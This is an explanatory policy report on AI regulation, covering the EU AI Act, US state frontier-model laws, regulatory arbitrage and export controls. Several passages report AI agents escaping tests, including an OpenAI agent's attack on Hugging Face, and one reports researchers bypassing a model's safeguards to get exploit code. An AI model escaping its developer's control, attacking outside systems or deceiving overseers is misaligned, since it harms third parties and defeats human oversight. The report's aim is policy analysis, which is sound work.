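OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the incidents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

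Enforcement could also hurt EU trade. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google in July under a different law on digital markets, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. A fine for OpenAI could therefore hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The American government is also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, although it has no general AI law like the EU's. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October.

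### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Office may lack the power to act on these incidents because they happened during testing, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly applies and that the law's drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped.

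An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident would meet that condition because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission also told Soares that developers' duties on a model's severe risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Yet the Commission's guidance for the public puts research and development before release outside the Act. The two statements are compatible if the duties cover a model's whole life but bind the developer only once it releases the model. Then a company that sells a model in Europe would have to show that it had managed the risks during training and testing. The duties would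 not apply to a model that was never released, even if it had hacked someone during development.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and its main concepts concern putting things on the market. The power to withdraw a product is of limited use against a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

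If the Commission's interpretation prevails, the EU will gain some influence over how laboratories in San Francisco run their tests, which product rules normally can't regulate. But on the official's account, the EU could act only after an agent had escaped from a test and affected the EU market, so it couldn't intervene under the Act if the agent damaged only American companies.

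## Are rules for the most powerful models converging?

Rules for the most powerful AI models have become more alike, but mostly by adopting commitments the leading developers had already made. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and much of the wording in the three laws is identical. The EU's code of practice contains many of the same duties, as do promises that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The state laws cover at least part of what developers do internally, because the plans must address risks from models used only inside the company. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers such internal work.

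### What the rules require

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they would add and how they protect the model from theft. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

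A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat these definitions almost word for word.

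| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Signatories' frontier models |
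| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments | Same, plus registration with the state | Same, plus registration with the state | Safety framework, evaluation, risk reduction, security | Safety framework; withhold models whose risks are unacceptable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
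| Outside checks | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory yearly audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Optional |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the Act | None |

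The penalties differ most. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest penalty for one violation in New York or Illinois.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: these five, California's failed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require developers to have a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess their models' risks and reduce them. Nearly all also require developers to protect their models from theft.

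The nine differ more over which models, companies and harms they cover, and the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the states. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that three models had passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations by May 2026, and that about fifteen more fell between that and the EU's lower threshold. Outsiders have to guess at these figures, and newer models have probably passed the American threshold since. The American texts cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, and most also cover loss of control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and it requires developers to report incidents that harm even one person.

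### How the stricter bills lost ground

California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists its main provisions. Developers would have needed safety procedures and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have needed an outside audit every year. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

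Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same 10^26 threshold and also leaves out small developers. How demanding the duties were probably influenced his decisions more than the threshold did.

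SB 53 became less strict as it moved through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version that required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits this requirement. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

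New York's bill also started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the revised text on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The revision removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

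Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that some changes instead added requirements to New York's law, including a public report for each new model and registration for large developers. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline and created a state office, funded by the developers, that can add reporting requirements without new legislation. California's officials can only recommend changes to their own law's definitions.

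### A common minimum, or only what companies would accept?

Two days after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in another law firm's note, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described the same law as adding to "an emerging patchwork".

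The first description fits frontier models better. Phillips-Robins and Singer argue that because New York copied so much of California's text, developers haven't faced the heavy extra burden that critics of state laws predicted. A company can write one safety framework and use it in all three states. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company can meet them all by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in danger.

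People who wanted stronger rules agree that the laws are similar, but think the requirements they share are too weak. CSIS finds that state bills tended to lose their most disputed provisions as they advanced, and that other bills quickly moved towards SB 53 once it had passed. SB 53 states, among its reasons, that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. On this reading, the states mostly wrote companies' existing practices into law and dropped the duties that would have changed them.

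Both accounts can be true, since one is about the cost of complying with several laws and the other is about how much those laws protect people. Even a law that only copies existing practice can be useful, because it makes the practice harder to abandon. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone develop biological weapons, and a rival is about to release first. Without a law, the developer could quietly skip the test. Under SB 53, skipping it would be a violation, and lying about it would be another. But the developer could still drop the test from its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

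New York's retreat looks more like what William Magnuson calls a "race to the middle", in which states settle on moderate rules that companies already know, than a race to the bottom. The state's law applies to models used there, wherever the developer is based, so New York had little business to gain by weakening it. Hochul gave no public explanation, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think she favored California's version because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

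It doesn't look much like a Brussels effect either. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's alignment a "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. CSIS thinks the American and European texts developed together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that drafted the EU code's section on reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Mostly the same companies lobbied everywhere. The 10^26 threshold came from a 2023 order by President Biden that predates all of these laws.

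### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028, although California had dropped outside audits. This suggests that states can agree on more than what companies already accepted. Capitol News Illinois reports that Governor JB Pritzker, when signing the law, accepted that Congress ought to pass something similar but blamed special interests for its failure to do so.

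Illinois took most of California's law and added a strong duty that California had considered and rejected, an outside audit. This is good evidence that a common text can serve as a minimum. The audit may also help people in other states, because a developer that uses one framework everywhere will have it audited for Illinois and must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law also requires outside audits.

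But the auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including the promises in its own framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company that promises only to "consider" extra safeguards for a model that can help design a virus could pass by considering them.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as European device makers choose and pay their notified bodies. To limit this conflict of interest, Illinois bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result. A developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The state may not notice, because the developer can black out trade secrets and security details even in the copy that officials see. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet how strict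 they will be.

The EU code asks for a different outside check, in which independent experts evaluate the model itself. Developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that they shouldn't "grade their own homework".

### Who signed the EU code

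When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright.

Meta must still meet its duties under the Act even though it refused to sign. It has to persuade the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more questions. The same is true of xAI for the duties on documentation and copyright.

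The clearest practical difference may be in outside evaluation. The Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but doesn't require an outsider to do it. Signatories have promised to use outside evaluators unless an exception applies. Meta could argue that its own staff's tests are enough, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that.

### China's commitments

None of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison is Chinese, so the "emerging global baseline" it describes comes mostly from America and Europe. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close links to the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect data and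 infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

Much of this would be familiar to a Western developer. But the Seoul signatories also promised to set limits in advance on acceptable risk and to hold back any model that exceeded them. The Chinese text has much less about such limits.

China's official guidance has moved in the same direction. A national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons and the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems, as well as more traditional Chinese concerns about content. The framework is not binding. The checks China does enforce before launch mainly concern what a service tells the public, so a chatbot could pass them without anyone testing whether it can help build a weapon.

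The American thresholds may miss some Chinese models. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on the final training of its R1 model, which attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Lawmakers removed a provision from New York's bill that would have covered cheap models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The European Commission could still designate such a model, but California, New York and Illinois would have to change their laws to cover it.

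### Do similar texts lead to similar practice?

CSIS cites an Oxford study that found much agreement between companies' own safety frameworks and the EU code. It also cites several groups that graded what companies do, and their results were much less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. SaferAI's top score for risk management was 34%. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and every other leading developer a C or worse. These groups want stricter practice and chose their own criteria, but their grades show that companies with similar frameworks can behave quite differently.

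The release of Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much still depends on the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. That fits the promise made in Seoul, but as CSIS points out, no authority could have forced the company to restrict access. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky models might have given the state that power.

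In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute over SB 53. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without following its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The state attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law, but no penalty appears to have followed.

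Insiders could help officials find out whether companies keep their promises, but late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's new safeguards cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law.

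The law also did not cover the first serious accidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, called this a mistake. The attack fell outside the law because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed, and other harm counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A model that deceives its own developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

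New York and Illinois copied that definition, so their laws would probably not cover a similar attack either. The EU code uses a broader definition and requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Copying a law saves companies money, but it also spreads any drafting mistakes to the other states.

The accidents have weakened resistance to stronger rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a new bill, backed by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that would set "speed limits" on AI development. If it passes, New York and Illinois will have to decide whether to match it. New York's new office could tighten some reporting rules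 by itself.

Evidence of how developers apply the rules in practice should improve from January 2027, when California's emergency services office must start publishing a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. But the summary will combine the reports and leave out companies' names, so readers won't be able to tell whether two developers are applying the same rule in the same way.

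## Do AI developers move or withhold products to avoid strict rules?

When countries' rules differ, a developer can comply, lobby, move its headquarters, move a single activity such as training, delay or withhold a product, or keep serving customers in the strict country and ignore the law. Large developers often delay products, usually for less than a year. Many train models abroad, though there is little evidence that they do so to escape safety rules. Few have moved the whole company.

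### Moving the company

Bird, a Dutch company whose software businesses use to message their customers, is one of the few companies to have blamed AI rules for a move. In February 2025 its chief executive, Robert Vis, told Reuters that Bird would shift its main operations out of Europe, citing restrictive regulation and the difficulty of hiring skilled staff. The AI Act's first bans had applied for only about three weeks, so Bird was mostly reacting to rules it expected. Moving won't exempt Bird from the Act while it has European customers.

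The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that attracted wide attention in early 2025, moved from China to Singapore that summer and cut much of its Beijing staff, citing operating efficiency. Observers pointed instead to American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and selling them advanced chips, which are national-security rules, not product-safety rules. The move didn't free the company from Chinese scrutiny. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and within weeks the Chinese government began examining whether the sale complied with China's export rules.

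### Training where copyright law is weaker

Moving only a model's training abroad is easier, because a developer can rent computers there and keep its staff and customers where they are. A British copyright case shows how much the location of training can matter. The photo licensing company Getty Images sued London-based Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. British law has no explicit exception for commercial data mining, according to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap between copyright*, so the claim was a serious threat.

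Stability replied that all the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its claim about the training, which also ended a related claim over its database rights, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains.

British law can also forbid dealing in an imported article if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty still argued that this covered the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The High Court rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could count as an article, but held that the model was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works", as DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) reports.

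University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train abroad beyond the reach of UK copyright law. That is probably right in practice, although the court in the Getty case never ruled on it. Getty withdrew its training claim before the court decided it, and the judge had wording added to a later order to make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

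The judge let Getty appeal on the import question, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy of any picture. If Getty wins, offering the model for download in Britain could become unlawful. But Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the online version runs on servers abroad, so its weights never enter the country. A developer could avoid the ruling by keeping the weights abroad and giving British customers access through a website.

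The case doesn't show that British law led Stability to train abroad, since access to computing power could also explain the choice. Training in the United States still carries legal risk. Getty has sued Stability there too, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle an American case over pirated books.

The EU has tried to close this gap by tying copyright duties to the sale of a model. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs from data mining. According to the AI Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training takes place. A developer that trains in Texas and sells in France is therefore supposed to exclude the pictures of a photographer in Lyon who has opted out.

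It isn't clear how well this will work. Copyright law is territorial, a preamble can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, and the Act doesn't make copying in Texas an infringement in France. The AI Office can fine a developer that lacks a proper policy, but the Act gives the photographer no right to damages. Closing the gap could also make compliance harder. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies must trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If the EU, Britain and Brazil each applied their own copyright rules to training anywhere in the world, developers couldn't escape by moving, but a single training run would have to satisfy all three.

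### Training where the chips are

Chinese developers have moved training abroad to get computing power. American export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips, but data centres in South-East Asia have been able to buy the chips and rent them out. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in the region. The practice had grown since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China on chips it had stockpiled.

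This is regulatory arbitrage, and much of it appears to have been legal. The US Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026, would let the department control remote access to restricted technology, which could include rented chips.

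### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several well-known AI products. The table lists cases from 2024 and 2025.

| Product | Delayed or withheld in the EU | Reason the company gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | June 2024 | Irish privacy regulator asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts | Launched in March 2025, with text chat only |
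| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Competition law | Launched in March 2025, five months after the United States |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | July 2024 | Unpredictable regulation, mainly privacy law | Licences still excluded EU users in April 2025 |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode | September 2024 | No law named in the announcement | Launched in October 2024 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | No law named in the announcement | Launched in February 2025 |
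| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | Competition law | Launched in December 2025 |

The AI Act didn't clearly cause any of these delays. Five of the six began before February 2025, when the Act's first duties took effect. OpenAI also kept Sora out of Britain and Switzerland, which don't have the Act. Uncertainty about the coming law may have made companies more cautious, but when they gave a reason, it was usually privacy or competition law.

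Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals, and said that opening its systems could put users' privacy at risk. Apple has also asked the EU to repeal the law, so it had a reason to make the law look harmful. A company can delay a feature to lobby against a law as well as to comply with it.

Regulators can gain from a delay, as Meta's case shows. After the pause, the company gave Europeans clearer notice and an easier way to object, and it started training on adults' public posts in May 2025. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. Europeans had waited about nine months for the assistant, but those who wanted to keep their posts out of the training data had a better chance of doing so.

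Five of the six products eventually launched in the EU, as one would expect if the EU market is worth more than the cost of complying. The exception, Llama, was free to download, so Meta gave up less revenue by withholding it than it would have with a paid product.

### When the supplier's government cuts off access

In June 2026, people outside the United States lost access to two AI models because of an American rule. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

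The government had in effect divided the market by nationality, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

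Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology before this order, and that counting online use as an export contradicted the department's published advice. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed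 its own AI.

The episode also changed the product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, trained in cooperation with the government, that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Users everywhere got the same filter, much as in the Brussels effect, except that the pressure came from the developer's own government and no legislature had written a rule.

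### Serving a strict market from abroad

A large developer has too much to lose to break European law openly, but a small operator may have no office, staff or bank account that a European regulator can reach. For example, in October 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered ClothOff, a website that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, to stop processing Italians' data. Its operator was a company in the British Virgin Islands. The AI Act now bans such systems too.

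Authorities can press internet providers to block such a site, app stores and search engines to remove it, and payment companies to cut it off. The operator can reopen under another name, but enforcement still has some effect. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024. By mid-2025, ten were offline or no longer open to Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

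A company can be hard to punish even when regulators know where it is based. Clearview AI, a small American firm, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet so that police could search them. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, but it has no European office and told the Dutch regulator that it could not enforce its fine. In Britain, the company is still contesting whether privacy law covers it. A tribunal cancelled its £7.5 million fine in 2023 because its customers were foreign police forces, a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025, and the dispute went to the Court of Appeal in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

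These methods work only while users reach a model through someone's website. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy at home, and many people can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A site that hosts models can delete its own copy but not the ones people have already downloaded. Similarly, Meta can't see whether someone in Madrid is running a Llama model that its licence doesn't let Europeans use. Large companies will mostly obey the licence to avoid a lawsuit. Regulators can punish harmful use by everyone else after they discover it, but they can't recall the model.

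### Choosing among the EU's own test schemes

Companies may also be able to seek more lenient regulators without leaving the EU. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national schemes may interpret the Act differently, which would tempt companies into "sandbox arbitrage", or choosing the country with the most lenient sandbox.

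Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants and wants to join a regulatory sandbox. Officials in one country would tell it to test for bias after every update, while those in another would accept one test a year. The company has a reason to apply to the second country, which may welcome it because governments hope that a useful sandbox will attract AI businesses. European device makers could similarly choose among notified bodies, with the results described earlier.

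Companies gain less from shopping around for a lenient sandbox, because a sandbox can't relax the Act's requirements and completing one doesn't create a presumption that the product complies. Lenient guidance could still help a company, since following the officials' guidance in good faith protects it from fines under the Act, and assessors must take the sandbox's report into account. Ahern wants the Commission and the board of national representatives to set common rules before practices diverge. Ahern also worries that companies may find the sandboxes too unattractive to join, in which case arbitrage among them would hardly matter.

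### Do rules decide where developers work?

Talent, capital and electricity seem to matter more than safety rules in where AI developers locate. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, although California was the first state to regulate frontier models. This is only modest evidence, because California's duties are light and leaving wouldn't free a company from them if it still served Californians. America's lead in capital also predates the duties in the EU's AI Act. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, against $4.5 billion in Britain, which had no AI law either.

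Cheaper electricity can save a developer more than compliance paperwork costs. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240,000 megawatt-hours. If power costs $50 per megawatt-hour in one country and $120 in another, the developer saves $16.8 million by training in the first. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. For its first large data centre, xAI chose an empty factory in Memphis, where it could get a building and power quickly.

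A rule that delayed training for several months could cost a developer far more than the electricity, especially if rivals kept working. Chinese companies have already moved their training to get access to chips. But current AI safety laws mostly impose duties that developers can meet wherever they are, so how companies behave under these laws is weak evidence of what they would do if one country limited training itself.

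## Are governments loosening AI rules to compete with one another?

Few developers have left a country to escape its safety rules, but governments may still loosen those rules because they fear losing business or falling behind a rival. Since January 2025, several governments have delayed, dropped or attacked AI rules, often citing foreign competition. Most of these cases aren't clear examples of a race to the bottom, and in 2026 some of the same governments began to add rules.

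### What would count as a race

Governments loosen rules for many reasons. Voters may elect a party that dislikes regulation, for example, or officials may find that a rule doesn't work. Good evidence of a race would be a record showing that a government weakened or dropped a rule partly because of competition from a particular jurisdiction. Japan's 2013 reform of regenerative medicine meets this standard, because the lobbyists behind it compared Japan's approvals with South Korea's. General talk of competitiveness is weaker evidence, since politicians use it to defend almost any economic policy.

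The test can miss competition when officials relax a rule to keep a company from leaving but don't say so, and it can overstate competition when politicians blame a foreign rival for a change they wanted anyway.

### Europe's digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act before its rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. The proposal, known as the digital omnibus on AI, was part of a much wider effort to simplify EU law. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

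The European Parliament passed the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

| Provision | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed sensitive uses | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards were ready, or by 2 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027 |
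| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Once standards were ready, or by 2 August 2028 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Registration of listed systems that the provider considers low-risk | Required | Removed | Kept, with changes |
| AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

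The omnibus mostly postponed duties, and lawmakers undid some of the Commission's cuts. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists registration among the duties the law changed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, concludes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach is intact.

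But a delay can have permanent effects. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the requirements, which would have applied to it from the start under the original dates.

One of the two main reasons supporters gave for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. The Commission's original design would have started the duties early if the standards were ready, which suggests this concern was genuine. The final law uses fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive sooner.

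The other reason was competitiveness. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes one of Parliament's negotiators as saying that the EU needed to "make it easier to build AI in Europe". In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules, a year after writing an influential report on how far Europe's economy had fallen behind those of the United States and China. Foreign competition was part of the debate, but late standards would have been a good reason for some delay even without it.

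American trade pressure was probably a smaller influence. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. But Washington complained mostly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please American AI developers, it would probably have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models, but it left those largely unchanged. Giving way to a tariff threat also differs from racing other governments to attract AI companies, because the aim is to protect exporters.

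### The American campaign against AI rules

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he issued another that described earlier AI policies as barriers to American leadership. Competition was clearly one reason, but his party had also promised the repeal during the election campaign and objected to the politics of Biden's order.

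Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from filling the gap. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. This is the clearest attempt to drop rules because of a named competitor, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

That November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" to replace 50 state regimes, again warning about China. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an order on 11 December created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement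 that some state AI laws conflict with federal law and are therefore invalid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, because that power belongs mainly to Congress.

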